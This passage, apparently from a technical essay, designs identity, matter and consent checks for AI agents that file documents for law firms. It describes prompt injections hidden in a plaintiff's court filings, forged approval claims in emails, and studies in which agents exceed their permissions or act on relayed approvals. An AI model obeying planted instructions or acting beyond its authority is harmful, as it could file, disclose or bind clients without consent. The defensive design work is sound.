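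Most of these components exist, but NIST has not yet finished a guide to combining them for agents. In February 2026, NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) proposed a project on the subject and asked for comments on how to identify and authorize agents, audit their actions and limit prompt injection. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). By November, NIST's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "super intelligence"), had a summary of those comments but no draft project description. A law firm that deploys a filing agent now has to write its own rules for delegation and revocation.

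### The confused deputy

In 1988, the programmer Norm Hardy described a fault that can occur even if every login is correct. A company ran a compiler, a program that translates code, on a computer it shared among customers. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could choose the file for its debugging output, and one user named the billing file in the same directory. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it was acting for both the company and the user and had no way to keep their permissions separate.

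A filing agent can make the same mistake. Suppose a firm connects its agent to a partner's filing account. An associate who is allowed to draft but not file in the case tells the agent to "get the sanctions motion in". The agent submits the motion, and the court's system accepts it because the partner is allowed to file in that case. The associate has used the agent to do something the firm did not permit, perhaps without realizing it. A gate that checked only the partner's rights would have allowed the filing.

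One remedy is to allow only what both the agent and the associate may do. That would stop the unauthorized filing, but it would also stop the associate from filing on the partner's express instructions. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are tokens that combine the name of a resource with permission to use it. A program then uses the permission that came with the request and has no general rights of its own. In the law firm, the agent would have no filing rights between tasks. The partner would issue a grant for the sanctions motion, and the associate would pass it to the agent with the task. If the associate had no grant to pass on, the gate would block the filing.

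Bucci and colleagues use "confused deputy 2.0" for a version of the confused deputy problem in which text misleads the agent without breaking any access rule. Legal agents read a great deal of text written by opponents. In August 2026, Mealey's reported that a Connecticut judge had found prompt injections in a self-represented plaintiff's court filings (*Judge Strips Pro Se Plaintiff Of Electronic Filing After AI Prompt Injections*, 2026). At least one was meant to influence how an AI reviewing the case would rule. A similar passage could claim that the partner wants something filed. The gate should therefore identify who gave an instruction from the firm's task system, where that person has logged in, and never from text that the agent has read or written.

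### What federal courts say about filing accounts

To file in a US federal court, the firm also needs an account it does not control. Lawyers file through CM/ECF (Case Management/Electronic Case Files), which they access with accounts on PACER, the courts' public records service. Individual courts add their own rules.

Those rules assume that the account holder is a person. *Only Attorneys & Pro Se Litigants May E-File*, from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, limits registration to attorneys and people representing themselves because the login and password together count as the filer's signature. *Administrative Procedures for Electronic Filing* (2022), from the Middle District of Florida, likewise defines an e-filer as a registered lawyer or a self-represented litigant whom the court has authorized.

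The rules on shared credentials are less consistent. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California lets an attorney share a login with a paralegal or assistant who files on the attorney's behalf. The April 2024 version of PACER's *Policy & Procedures* restricted an account to its holder's own use unless the registration form specified otherwise, and made the holder responsible for preventing unauthorized use. But PACER's *MFA Tips and Resources* (2025) explains that people who share an account can register up to ten authentication apps on it and label each with its user's name.

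*Filing Agents*, from the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of New Mexico, describes an arrangement much closer to proper delegation. An attorney's employee gets a separate login, linked to the attorney's account. The public docket shows the attorney's name, while the system records which employee filed. The attorney can view a log of the employee's transactions and deactivate the login. However, by default the employee has the same access as the attorney, except for online payments and sealed documents, so the attorney has to act to narrow it. An employee linked to several attorneys switches between them with a "Change user" button, and could file under the wrong attorney's name by mistake.

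Courts have also made passwords harder to misuse. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Middle District of Louisiana announced that everyone with filing access would need multifactor authentication by the end of 2025. Users enter their password and a one-time code from an app, which often generates a new code every 30 seconds. A correct code normally suggests that the account holder, or a colleague with a registered app, is present. But some filing software, including NextChapter, can store the secret that generates the codes and answer the prompt itself. A successful login then shows that the software has the secret, but not that the lawyer is present.

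In its *Updated PACER Password Standards*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania tells all PACER users to change their passwords every 180 days. An agent that relies on an old stored password could lose access on the day of a deadline.

PACER's *Are there any limits to electronic filing privileges?* says that in all federal districts, nobody may extract data from CM/ECF with a program or script that the court has not provided. The rule does not mention programs that submit documents. Violations may lead to criminal prosecution or a civil action, and a court can suspend filing privileges if it believes someone is misusing them.

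PACER's *Developer Resources* describes some supported automation, including a way for software to log in and search the national index of cases. It also documents interfaces that let bankruptcy software upload petitions and let creditors file claims in batches, but it lists no equivalent for civil cases in district courts. According to PACER's manual for the login interface, automated logins by filers must include a flag stating that the filer complies with the redaction rules. These rules require filers to remove details such as Social Security numbers and the names of children. Software that always sets the flag makes that statement for the lawyer even if nobody has looked at the document.

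Courts are more direct about outside vendors. *Be Wary of Third-Party Access to PACER Credentials* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia, 2023) warns that giving a vendor an account's credentials also gives it access to sealed documents, which violates court orders and the policy of the Judicial Conference, the federal courts' policy-making body. *Protecting Your CM/ECF Account Credentials* (U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Northern District of New York, 2023) goes further, telling filers not to use services that link directly to their PACER accounts.

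None of these notices mentions AI agents, so firms must work from rules written for people and conventional software. An agent that logs in as a partner looks like the partner to the court, which will presume that the partner signed whatever the agent files. Only the firm's own log can show that an agent was involved and who gave it the task. California's permission for staff does not clearly extend to software, and New Mexico's filing agents must be individuals employed by an attorney or trustee.

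A firm that runs its own filing software could argue that the program is the lawyer's tool, like a web browser. That argument is much weaker if a vendor hosts the agent, because an outsider then holds the lawyer's credentials. Until the courts address agents directly, the cautious course in a district court is to have the agent prepare the filing and a lawyer or authorized staff member log in and submit it after the gate approves it. This adds a few minutes per filing, and the court's rules cover the person who logs in.

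### Proof of which software is running

Attestation is cryptographic proof of which software is running. In a typical design, a security chip records a fingerprint of each program as the computer loads it. The gate sends the chip a new random number, and the chip signs that number together with the fingerprints, using a key that never leaves the chip. The gate verifies the signature and compares the fingerprints with those of the versions the firm has approved. The random number prevents an attacker from reusing an old signed response.

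This is stronger evidence than a credential alone. If a thief copies the agent's credential to another computer, or a developer adds an untested filing function, the fingerprint will not match. But the chip can only verify software on its own machine. Many agents send their text to a model on a vendor's servers, and the vendor could change that model without affecting the firm's fingerprints.

Attestation does not detect prompt injection either, because the hostile instruction arrives as data and leaves the program unchanged. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation is All You Need*, call the result a "hijacked authorized agent", which has valid credentials and permissions but is no longer doing its task. They study supercomputers, where an agent working on one project often inherits access to all its user's other projects. A partner's filing account is similarly broad, covering every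 case in which the partner appears.

Li and colleagues propose attesting to an agent's behaviour as well as its identity. Their system, AEGIS, receives a list of the files, network addresses and tools that a task requires. It monitors the agent and can suspend or terminate its job if the agent goes beyond the list. In their tests, these limits alone detected 75% of attacks, and adding patterns from known injections raised the figure to 100%. The 100% figure applies to attacks with recognizable patterns, so it is a poor guide to how the system would handle new ones.

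AEGIS also acts too late for a court filing. In the main test it gathered evidence once per second, which may be quick enough to interrupt a long data transfer, but a filing could be complete before the next reading. A legal gate has to compare the action with the task before submission. The token makes this possible. If an agent assigned to file a motion for sanctions is hijacked and tries to dismiss the case, its token will cover only the motion.

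### The identity check on the sanctions motion

Suppose the partner represents the client in the case and, on 19 March, authorizes the associate to file the sanctions motion. The next morning, the associate assigns the task to the agent, which calls the filing function at 10:15. The gate reads the agent's credential, attestation and token. It then checks the firm's task system, its staff register, the list of lawyers who have appeared in the case, the partner's grant and the current revocation list.

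| Question | True | False | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which software is it? | The credential is valid and the fingerprint matches an approved version | The fingerprint matches no approved version | The attestation service does not answer |
| Which person is it working for? | The token and the task system both name the associate | The task system names someone else | The task system has no entry |
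| What may that person do? | The partner may file in the case and has authorized the associate to file this motion | The partner's grant limits the associate to drafting | There is no written grant, though the partner may have given one orally |
| Did the authority reach the agent? | The token covers this task and is still in force | The associate cancelled the task at 09:50 | The revocation list is unavailable |

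The four answers combine the same way as the gate's four checks, so a single false answer makes the result false even if other answers are unknown. On the facts above, the identity check returns true, and the gate refuses the filing only because of the timing.

If there is no written grant, the gate can escalate to the partner, who can issue one. If the attestation service is down, the gate refuses and the agent can try again later, because nobody can confirm the fingerprint by looking at the agent's output.

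The gate also has to verify, with a second identity check, that the reply comes from the partner. Zagarella (2026), in *Pre-Action Risk-Graded Assurance for Agent Interactions*, suggests matching the strength of this check to the risk, from one authentication factor for minor actions to several for serious ones. The proposal is an individual draft with no official standing, but the principle suits a law firm. A partner might approve a change-of-address notice with one tap on a phone but need a full login to authorize filing a sanctions motion.

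## Checking that the action belongs to the right matter

A filing in the wrong case can pass the identity check, since a partner with 40 cases is allowed to file in all of them. The matter check compares the proposed action with the firm's and the court's records of the case.

Law firms made this kind of mistake before they had AI agents. On 3 October 2023, a staff member at the London firm Vardags meant to apply for a final divorce order for one client, but opened another client's file on the courts' online portal and applied there. According to *Online Platforms* (Park and Murray, 2024), the two clients had similar names. The application went in at 5.14pm and the system granted the divorce at 5.35pm (*Williams v Williams*, McFarlane, 2024). Vardags discovered the error two days later.

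Nearly everything the portal could have checked was in order. Vardags represented the wife, the court had already made the conditional order that comes first, and she had been free to apply for the final order since 21 September. But she had not told the firm to apply, and the portal could not detect that.

Sir Andrew McFarlane, the head of the family courts in England and Wales, refused to set the order aside. The procedure for correcting slips in court orders did not fit, because the mistake was in the application, not in anything the court had done. According to Legal Futures' *Leading law firm obtained order for client’s divorce “in error”*, he found no reported case of a court undoing a final order after "complete procedural regularity". Law Gazette reports that he also relied on the public interest in certainty and finality. Before this ruling, a more junior judge had purported to cancel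 the divorce, and the husband's barrister said his client spent months not knowing whether he was married.

### What the gate compares

For a filing, a service or a disclosure, the gate compares eight facts:

| Fact | Where the gate finds it | A mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Matter number | The firm's task system | The associate assigned a task in a different matter |
| Client | The matter register | The register lists another client with a similar name |
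| Parties | The court's docket | The motion names a defendant who is not in the case |
| Court | The docket | The case has moved to another district |
| Case number | The docket | Two digits are the wrong way round |
| Document version | The document management system | The file's fingerprint belongs to an earlier draft |
| Recipient | The matter register's list of contacts | The address belongs to a lawyer who has left the case |
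| Confidentiality status | The document management system and any court orders | The file is the unredacted version |

The gate cannot rely on the agent's own account of these facts, because the agent may repeat mistakes from what it has read.

*Clinical Agents Don't Care* tested whether models notice such mistakes in medical records. Agents copied diagnosis codes from the headers of hospital visits into patients' records, and could answer "unknown" if unsure. Each agent received ten records for one patient. The researchers replaced one header with another patient's, changed one digit of the record number, or altered the age. Over 1.2 million tool calls, the six models missed most of these changes. GPT-4.1 answered "unknown" in 17.4% of runs with a swapped header, and never detected the subtler changes. GPT-5-chat never identified a mismatch, although it left out answers in 12.6% of cases.

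Those models are more than a year old, and newer ones may do better. Still, ordinary software compares two numbers digit by digit perfectly, so there is little reason to give that job to a language model. *Large Language Models in Clinical Neurology*, a review of the medical research, similarly calls for deterministic checks on patient identifiers before an agent's work reaches the record.

Missing information needs as much care as wrong information. Telepatia's *Patient Mismatch Guard* documents a commercial tool that compares the patient in the current session with the patient on the open chart before inserting text. The tool rereads the name from the chart each time, which is good practice, and ignores differences in accents, capitals and word order. But it fails open, so a missing name never blocks the insertion. A legal gate should return "unknown" if the parties field is blank, because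 a blank field doesn't match anything.

### Two cases for one client

Suppose the client in the sanctions example has two cases in the same federal court, one against a supplier and one against an insurer. The same partner appears in both, and the case numbers are 2:25-cv-01847 and 2:25-cv-01874. At the end of March, when timing is no longer an obstacle, the agent tries again to file the sanctions motion against the supplier but puts the insurer's case number in the request.

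A careless gate could approve this. It would look up 01874 in the matter register and find a real case, for the right client, in the right court, with the right partner. All these facts agree with one another because the gate derived them all from the number the agent supplied. To catch the error, the gate has to compare them with facts that do not depend on the agent's choice:

| Fact | From the agent's case number | From the task and the document | Match? |
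|---|---|---|---|
| Client | The client | The client | Yes |
| Court | The district court | The district court | Yes |
| Responsible partner | The partner | The partner | Yes |
| Case number | 2:25-cv-01874 | 2:25-cv-01847 | No |
| Opposing party | The insurer | The supplier | No |

The matter check returns false and the gate refuses the filing. The gate should not correct the number itself, because the agent may have either copied the number wrongly or attached the wrong motion. The agent can submit a new request with the right number.

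The token in the identity check also names the matter, so it would catch the same error if the associate had limited it to one case, but not if the associate had granted authority over all the client's cases.

A firm can also make the mistake less likely. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) includes a set of rules for a medical-records agent, written in Cedar, a language for access policies. The rules forbid the agent to retrieve clinical data without a patient identifier. If a search finds several patients, the rules block further work until the agent has narrowed the search to one. Before changing a record, the agent must restate the patient's name and date of birth, and the user must confirm them. Each session covers a single patient.

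The last rule is probably the most useful for a law firm. If the agent's session for the supplier case has no access to the insurer case, the agent has little chance to pick up the wrong number. The confirmation is weaker protection. In Williams, the husband's barrister pointed out that the portal had clearly displayed the parties' names and the case number, and the member of staff applied anyway.

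None of this helps if the person who assigns the task chooses the wrong matter. The motion provides a second source for checking the matter, because its first page names the court, the parties and the case number. In Williams, the application was made on an online form, and there was no separately drafted document to compare. In such a case, only a record of the client's instructions can reveal the error.

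### How far a court can repair the mistake

Some misdirected filings do no lasting harm. In the second example, the notice of appeal belongs in the district court that entered the judgment. If the agent sends it to the court of appeals instead, Rule 4(d) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure requires the clerk there to forward it, and it counts as filed on the day that clerk received it. The rule does not cover a notice filed in the right court under the wrong case number, and the party might then have to persuade a judge to accept it, perhaps after the deadline.

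Confidential information is harder to recover. When a document is filed, the federal filing system automatically emails a link to the other registered lawyers in the case. In the example, the insurer's lawyers could read about the client's dispute with the supplier before anyone at the firm called the clerk.

The same is true of documents filed without redaction. Rule 5.2 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure normally lets a filing show only the last four digits of a Social Security or bank account number, the year of a person's birth and a child's initials. Court clerks do not have to check that filings comply. People who file their own details unredacted and not under seal waive the rule's protection for them, but can ask the court for relief if they did so by mistake.

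The gate can require a record that a named person redacted the document, and check that the file in the request has the same fingerprint as the version that person produced. It can also search the file's text for patterns such as nine-digit numbers. The search has to cover all the text that software can read, because a black rectangle drawn over a number in a PDF may leave the number underneath. A person still has to look for children's names, since they have no fixed pattern.

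### Conflict checks and ethical walls

A document can also reach the wrong people inside the firm. Before accepting a new client, a law firm runs a conflict check, which searches its records for anyone on the other side whom it represents or used to represent. If only some of its lawyers have a conflict, the rules may allow the firm to accept the client if it sets up an ethical wall, meaning restrictions that keep those lawyers away from the file and from colleagues who work on it.

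In 1989, Brewer and Nash, in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy*, turned a similar practice in finance into a rule that a computer could enforce. They had in mind market analysts, who may not advise a company if they hold inside information about a competitor. The system groups all the files about one company into a dataset, and the datasets of competing companies into a conflict class. For a user s and a file f, the rule is:

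s may read f if and only if, for every file g that s has already read, dataset(f) = dataset(g) or class(f) ≠ class(g)

A new user can open any file. After reading Oil Company A's files, the user can still open Bank A's files but not Oil Company B's. A user who starts with Oil Company B's files cannot open Oil Company A's. The system therefore needs a history of what each user has read as well as a list of permissions.

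Brewer and Nash attach that history to the human user. If the system kept a separate history for each program, the user could read both competitors' files by opening them in different programs. By the same logic, two agents working with the same associate share one history. An agent with one memory for the whole firm would soon be unusable, because after reading one client's file it could not open the file of any other client in the same class. If five clients conflict with one another, the firm needs at least five users to cover them.

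A second rule addresses leaks through shared files. Suppose one analyst reads about Oil Company A and writes what they learn into Bank A's file. A colleague who works for Oil Company B and Bank A can then read it. Brewer and Nash prevent this by forbidding a user to write to one company's dataset while able to read confidential information in another's. Kessler's *On the Chinese Wall Model* (1992) considers this too restrictive and proposes extra walls that appear as information moves. Brewer and Nash's stricter rule is practical for an agent because it amounts to giving each session access to only one client's confidential files.

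Law firms have to base conflict classes on their conflict records and any consent clients have given, rather than on industries. A firm can often represent two oil companies in unrelated matters, but it can't represent a landlord and a tenant who are suing each other. The Brewer–Nash rule also wouldn't have stopped the agent from choosing the insurer's case number, because both cases belong to the same client.

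The firm also has to enforce the wall before the gate is involved. Internal research is routine and needs no permit, so the document management system must block the agent when it tries to open a file behind the wall. If the gate only blocks a later filing or message, the agent will already have read the file.

### Text written by opponents and strangers

Other people write much of a matter file, including the opponent's pleadings and emails, witness statements, and expert reports. Any of these documents could contain text meant to influence the agent.

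An example is the Connecticut case that Mealey's reported, Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group (August 2026), and *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026) quotes the decision at length. The plaintiff's filings contained text that software could read but people could not see. The text contained instructions for any AI system reviewing the filings to favour the plaintiff and treat a clerk's earlier ruling as an error. After the court warned against concealed text, the plaintiff hid more, some of it on the morning of the hearing. The plaintiff said the first message was part of an audit of the court's AI systems and the later ones were a joke. The judge did not find this credible and withdrew the plaintiff's permission to file electronically, so the plaintiff now has to file on paper.

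The hidden text affected no ruling, because the court does not use AI to review filings. A law firm whose agents read everything the other side sends is more exposed. The judge warned that "any incoming document becomes a potential vector". He also noted that Connecticut's new AI rule requires people to verify AI output but does not cover people who tamper with the input.

Medeiros and Ross, of the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, suggest scanning documents for suspicious instructions and removing hidden content. Both are worth doing, but visible text can cause the same problem. An opponent's open statement that the partner has agreed to a filing could be a lie or an honest misunderstanding, and nothing about it would cause a scanner to remove it.

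Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* that agents in a simulated law firm did not reliably tell planted instructions from genuine ones. The gate should therefore not depend on the agent making that distinction. Nothing in a matter file can count as an instruction or an approval, whoever appears to have written it. Even a genuine email from the partner is only a reason to look for the partner's approval in the firm's approval system.

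The court's docket needs particular care because it is a system of record that also contains the opponent's words. In federal courts, lawyers usually enter their own filings and write some of the docket description. The gate can rely on the case number, the list of parties and the system's date stamp on each filing, but it should treat the description of an opponent's filing, and the filing itself, as the opponent's account.

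### What tests on medical records suggest

The closest measured parallel to a matter check comes from medicine, where an agent must match information to the right patient. In *MedToolFault and MedGuard*, Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks in a simulated records system and deliberately made their tools fail. MedToolFault is the test, and MedGuard is a software layer between the agent and its tools that detects faults and tries to recover from them.

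The test has six kinds of fault, including temporary errors, outdated results and patient mismatches. In a mismatch, the agent asks for one patient's results and the tool returns another's. The test ran each model on the same 806 faults with and without MedGuard, and 104 of them were patient mismatches. MedGuard checks which patient each result belongs to. If a result belongs to the wrong patient, MedGuard reads the requested patient's record again and never relabels the data it has received.

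A run counted as a success only if the agent gave the right answer, made every required change to the record and made no forbidden change, such as writing in the wrong patient's chart. On tasks that the models could solve when the tools worked, agents without MedGuard failed in 32.2% to 67.8% of runs with faults. MedGuard raised the success rate on these tasks by 13.7 to 46.6 percentage points. Both ranges combine all six kinds of fault, so the figures for patient mismatches alone may differ.

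Zhan and colleagues also tried giving the agents a checklist that told them to verify identity, evidence and the outcome of each change. In runs with faults, GPT-OSS-20B succeeded 70.0% of the time without help, 69.4% with the checklist and 92.2% with MedGuard. Ministral-3-8B rose from 49.0% to 59.9% with the checklist and to 79.4% with MedGuard. MedGuard clearly did better than the checklist for three of the four models tested this way. This is good evidence for putting the check in software outside the model.

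The effect on safety was mixed. Across 202 runs per model that required a change to a record, MedGuard reduced the number of runs with a forbidden change from 67 to 5 for Gemma-3-12B but increased it from 125 to 174 for Llama-3.1-8B. MedGuard is designed to help agents finish their tasks, and an agent that finishes more tasks has more chances to write something wrong. A legal gate's task is simpler because it can refuse a mismatched filing and leave the correction to someone else.

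MedGuard also made one model, Qwen3.5-9B, much less useful in a further set of tasks. Its successes fell from 481 to 297 out of 732, while its forbidden changes fell from 12 to none. In the logs, MedGuard replaced detailed error messages with a general one, and the model then kept repeating invalid requests. When a legal gate refuses a filing because the case number does not match the task, it should give the agent that reason.

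These results only partly apply to law. Zhan and colleagues tested small models in a simulation and do not claim that MedGuard is ready to authorize clinical actions without human oversight. The mismatches in their tests were also errors in what the agent read, whereas a wrong-case filing is an error in where the agent sends something. *Clinical Agents Don't Care* is closer to a wrong-case filing because its agents wrote codes into records whose identifying details did not match.

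Medical records are also easier to match than legal ones. Each result in the simulated system referred to one patient, but a settlement agreement may properly belong to three matters. A case gets a new number when it moves to another district or goes to appeal, and a judge who consolidates several cases may want all filings under one of their numbers. The matter register therefore has to record which numbers belong together and which one to use for each kind of filing. If the register does not yet include the judge's latest order, the gate should return "unknown" and ask the lawyer responsible for the case.

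## Checking consent and handing decisions to people

The consent check looks for records that the client has agreed to the action and that a responsible lawyer has approved it. The record of client agreement was missing for the mistaken divorce application in *Williams v Williams*.

Client consent and lawyer approval are easy to confuse because people often give both by saying "yes, go ahead". Consent establishes that the client wants the action and accepts its consequences, while approval establishes that the document is fit to send and who is responsible for it. Even if a partner had checked and approved every line of the divorce application, the wife would still not have asked for it.

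### Which actions need which

The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes the Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which nearly all US states have adopted with changes. Under Rule 1.2(a), the client decides the objectives of the case, including whether to settle. The lawyer consults the client about how to pursue them and may take steps that the client has impliedly authorized.

Under Rule 1.6(a), a lawyer needs the client's informed consent to reveal information about the case, unless the client has impliedly authorized the disclosure or an exception applies. Consent is informed only if the lawyer has explained the main risks and alternatives. A client who clicks "accept" on a portal without that explanation has not given informed consent.

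A firm could turn these rules into a table for the gate:

| Action | Client's consent | Lawyer's approval |
|---|---|---|
| Filing a change-of-address notice | Implied | Needed, because a lawyer signs it |
| Filing a motion for sanctions | Usually implied, after consultation | Needed |
| Filing a notice of appeal | Needed for the decision to appeal | Needed |
| Settling or dropping a claim | Needed for these terms | Needed |
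| Sending a confidential document to an outsider | Informed consent, unless the disclosure is implied or an exception applies | Needed |
| Accepting contract terms | Needed, because the terms bind the client | Needed if the firm is handling the contract |

The second row is debatable. A lawyer can normally choose tactics such as a sanctions motion, but a federal court may order the losing side to pay the other's expenses for the motion, so a cautious firm would ask the client. Where the table requires both consent and approval, the consent check returns true only if the gate finds both.

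### What the lawyer's signature covers

Under Rule 5(d)(3)(C) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, as reproduced on the website CustomsMobile, a filing counts as a person's signature if it goes through that person's filing account, the person authorized it and their name is on the signature block. If a partner authorizes a motion with their name on the signature block and someone else submits it through the partner's account, the partner has signed it.

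A motion the partner never authorized therefore seems to be unsigned, even if it was filed through the partner's account. Under Rule 11(a), the court must strike an unsigned paper unless someone promptly corrects the omission. But the partner would first have to convince the judge that the motion was unsigned, because, according to PACER's *File a Case*, all courts with electronic filing treat the use of a lawyer's login as a signature. Under the Northern District of California's *Local Rule 5-1*, lawyers who let someone else file with their login remain fully responsible for the document. The U.S. Court of Federal Claims lets only an "authorized agent" of the account holder use the login, and that term may not cover software.

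The certification under Rule 11(b) covers more than legal arguments. The signer also certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that the paper has no improper purpose and that its factual claims have evidence behind them or are likely to after further investigation. The gate cannot check whether the partner made that inquiry.

Model Rules 5.1 and 5.3 require partners and supervising lawyers to make reasonable efforts to supervise other lawyers and any nonlawyer help. ABA Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, applies these duties to generative AI. The amount of checking a lawyer must do depends on the tool and the task, but a lawyer may not leave work that calls for professional judgment to the tool alone.

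Filevine's article in National Law Review overstates these duties. It calls the duty to supervise "absolute" and claims that, under Opinion 512, lawyers cannot supervise a tool unless they can explain how it reached its output. Under the opinion, lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what the tool can and cannot do. A partner can judge a motion by reading it and checking its sources, without reconstructing how the model wrote it.

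### California's SB 574

California has gone further than the ABA. Medeiros and Ross report that its governor signed SB 574 on 30 September 2026 and that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), forbids a lawyer to "delegate the practice of law to generative artificial intelligence". It defines generative AI but does not define "delegate" or "the practice of law".

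Lawyers disagree about how much this will change. Farella Braun + Martel's *SB 574 Advances*, written before the bill became law, notes that some commentators expected a major change, while the firm suspected the clause would do little to stop lawyers from using AI as a tool. Letting an agent file motions that no lawyer has read looks much more like delegation than letting it draft them. Until a court rules on the question, the safer reading is that a lawyer must approve each filing exactly as it will be submitted.

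The provision on citations is easier to turn into a check. Before a paper is filed in a California court, a lawyer responsible for submitting it must personally verify every citation. The gate can list the citations and require a lawyer to confirm each one. A paralegal's confirmation would not be enough. The court can sanction the lawyer and, except in unusual circumstances, must hold the firm jointly responsible, but it cannot fine a represented client for a breach of this provision.

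Lawyers who use generative AI must also disclose that use to the court for all documents they submit. It is unclear from the text whether this covers a brief that a person wrote and an agent merely filed. A gate could require the disclosure in every document an agent has handled, which would add one sentence to each.

Under Opinion 512, a lawyer may enter a client's information into an AI tool that learns from its users if the client gives informed consent, and standard wording in an engagement letter does not count. SB 574 forbids lawyers to enter confidential information into a system unless access is restricted to the lawyer and people the lawyer has authorized, who must be under a duty of confidentiality. It has no exception for client consent, so in California a gate should refuse an upload that breaks this rule even if the client has agreed to it.

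### Binding an approval to one action

Suppose the partner reads the sanctions motion on Thursday and approves it. Overnight, the agent corrects a date and replaces an exhibit. On Friday, the file has the same name and the system still shows the partner's approval, but the partner has not seen the revised version.

The gate prevents this with a cryptographic hash, the fingerprint described earlier. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a 256-bit number. The same file always gives the same number, a change of one character gives a different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same number. The gate proceeds as follows:

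1. It has the filing software produce the final document, including exhibits, signature block and date.
2. It computes the hash of that file.
3. It shows the approver the same file, with the recipient and the action.
4. If the approver agrees, it stores the hash with the details of the approval.
5. When the agent asks to file, it computes the hash again and compares the two.

For the sanctions motion, the stored approval might look like this:

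```
approved by:  the partner, after a full login
action:       file a motion for sanctions
matter:       the client's case against the supplier
recipient:    the federal court hearing the case
document:     SHA-256 hash of the motion and its exhibits
given:        19 March 2026, 16:40
expires:      20 March 2026, 18:00
ends early:   if the opponent withdraws or corrects the challenged paper
```

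The gate can reduce the whole approval to one number. If H is the hash function, then

h = H(action, matter, recipient, H(document), expiry)

When the request arrives, the gate computes h′ from the request's details and the stored expiry time, and the approval applies only if h′ = h. A different exhibit, court or case number changes h′, so the approval no longer applies and the gate must request a new one.

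The protection depends heavily on the third step. If the approver sees a preview that leaves out tracked changes, hidden text or an attachment, the hash covers material that nobody has reviewed. Harmless changes also void the approval, since saving a PDF again can alter its internal data without changing a visible word. Letting the software decide which changes are harmless would avoid some repeat approvals, but it would again allow material to change after a person has approved it.

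### Scope, expiry and withdrawal

Clients can approve some actions in advance. For example, a client could tell the firm to accept any settlement of at least $200,000. Under the ABA's comment to Rule 1.2, the lawyer may rely on that authorization unless circumstances change materially, and the client may revoke it at any time. The gate can check whether an offer meets the $200,000 minimum but cannot detect that a new witness has doubled the value of the claim, so standing consent needs an early expiry date and a lawyer to confirm that nothing important has changed.

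The gate should use fixed rules to compare the action with the recorded scope, because language models tend to interpret consent too broadly. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a model-based classifier that decides whether the company's coding agent may act without asking the user. The classifier let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged the consent. For instance, it took a user's request to tidy up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. In other cases, it treated approval of an earlier, similar action as approval of the new one.

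Approvals, like tokens, should expire when the reason for them ends. So after the gate blocks the sanctions motion on 20 March, the partner has to approve it again the following week.

Withdrawing consent should be much easier than giving it. If a client phones the receptionist and says "don't sign anything", the receptionist should be able to block the action at once, even though only the client and the responsible lawyer can authorize the action. A mistaken block takes only a phone call to fix unless a deadline is close, but a missed withdrawal could bind the client to a settlement.

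Some approval software treats a request as approved if nobody objects within, say, 48 hours, which is a poor setting for legal work. Under the ABA's comment on informed consent, a lawyer generally may not assume consent from a client's silence. The client may be on a plane, the message may be in a spam folder, or the client may be unhappy with the offer. If the waiting period ends without a reply, the consent check still returns "unknown", and the gate either sends the request to an authorized stand-in or blocks the action.

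### A relayed approval in a chat tool

Suppose the client is negotiating a supply contract. The supplier's outside lawyer emails the firm's paralegal to say that the supplier will sign today if the client accepts an indemnity cap of $500,000, which limits what the supplier must pay if its product causes the client a loss. The paralegal posts in the firm's chat tool, "They need us to accept the 500k cap, ok to go?" The partner replies, "fine by me". An agent that reads the channel then calls the function that accepts the terms.

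The client has not agreed to the cap, though nobody in this chain has lied or broken into anything. The partner may have meant that the cap was reasonable, that the paralegal could put it to the client, or that the contract could go out. The chat contains no copy of the contract, so nobody can tell which version the partner had in mind. If the client later disputes the cap, a court would have to decide whether the partner's three words authorized anything and whether the supplier was entitled to rely on them.

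Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) write in *Law at the Speed of AI* that current technical protocols can show that someone authorized an agent to act, but not under what legal authority the agent acted or whether anyone validly granted that authority. In the example, the chat log proves that a message came from the partner's account, but it doesn't settle the legal question of whether the partner had the client's authority to accept the cap.

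Blycha and colleagues propose AULA (Autonomy Under Law Architecture), which would register each AI system, link it to an identified legal person, and check its actions against machine-readable legal instruments while it runs. A firm can apply the idea on a small scale by attaching the source of the approver's authority, such as the client's signed instruction, to each approval. The full scheme would need registries and legislation, and Blycha and colleagues list its empirical validation as an open question.

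The agent cannot solve the problem by reading the messages more carefully. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, built 4,200 pairs of emails that differed in a single clause. In one pair, a contracts department sends a revised supplier agreement. One version claims that company policy has already authorized the assistant to send acknowledgments, and the other says only that an automated reply would be fine. Two prompt-injection detectors could barely distinguish the emails that claimed authority, scoring 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

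Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also gave the model LLaMA-3.3-70B permission only to summarize the emails. It sent a reply in 54.0% of the cases where an email falsely claimed authority and in 49.8% of the others. The false claim made little difference because the model already exceeded its permission about half the time without it. LLaMA-3.3-70B is old by current standards, but in separate tests that included more recent models, models applied permission for one request to another request in the same message in up to 65% of cases.

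They argue more broadly that an agent without independent evidence cannot distinguish a false claim of approval from a true one. Attackers will exploit an agent that believes such claims, but an agent that ignores them all will also ignore real approvals. The partner's chat message, like an email in the matter file, should therefore only prompt a request through the approval system. The request includes the contract, and the partner asks the client about the cap.

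### Whom the gate asks and what they see

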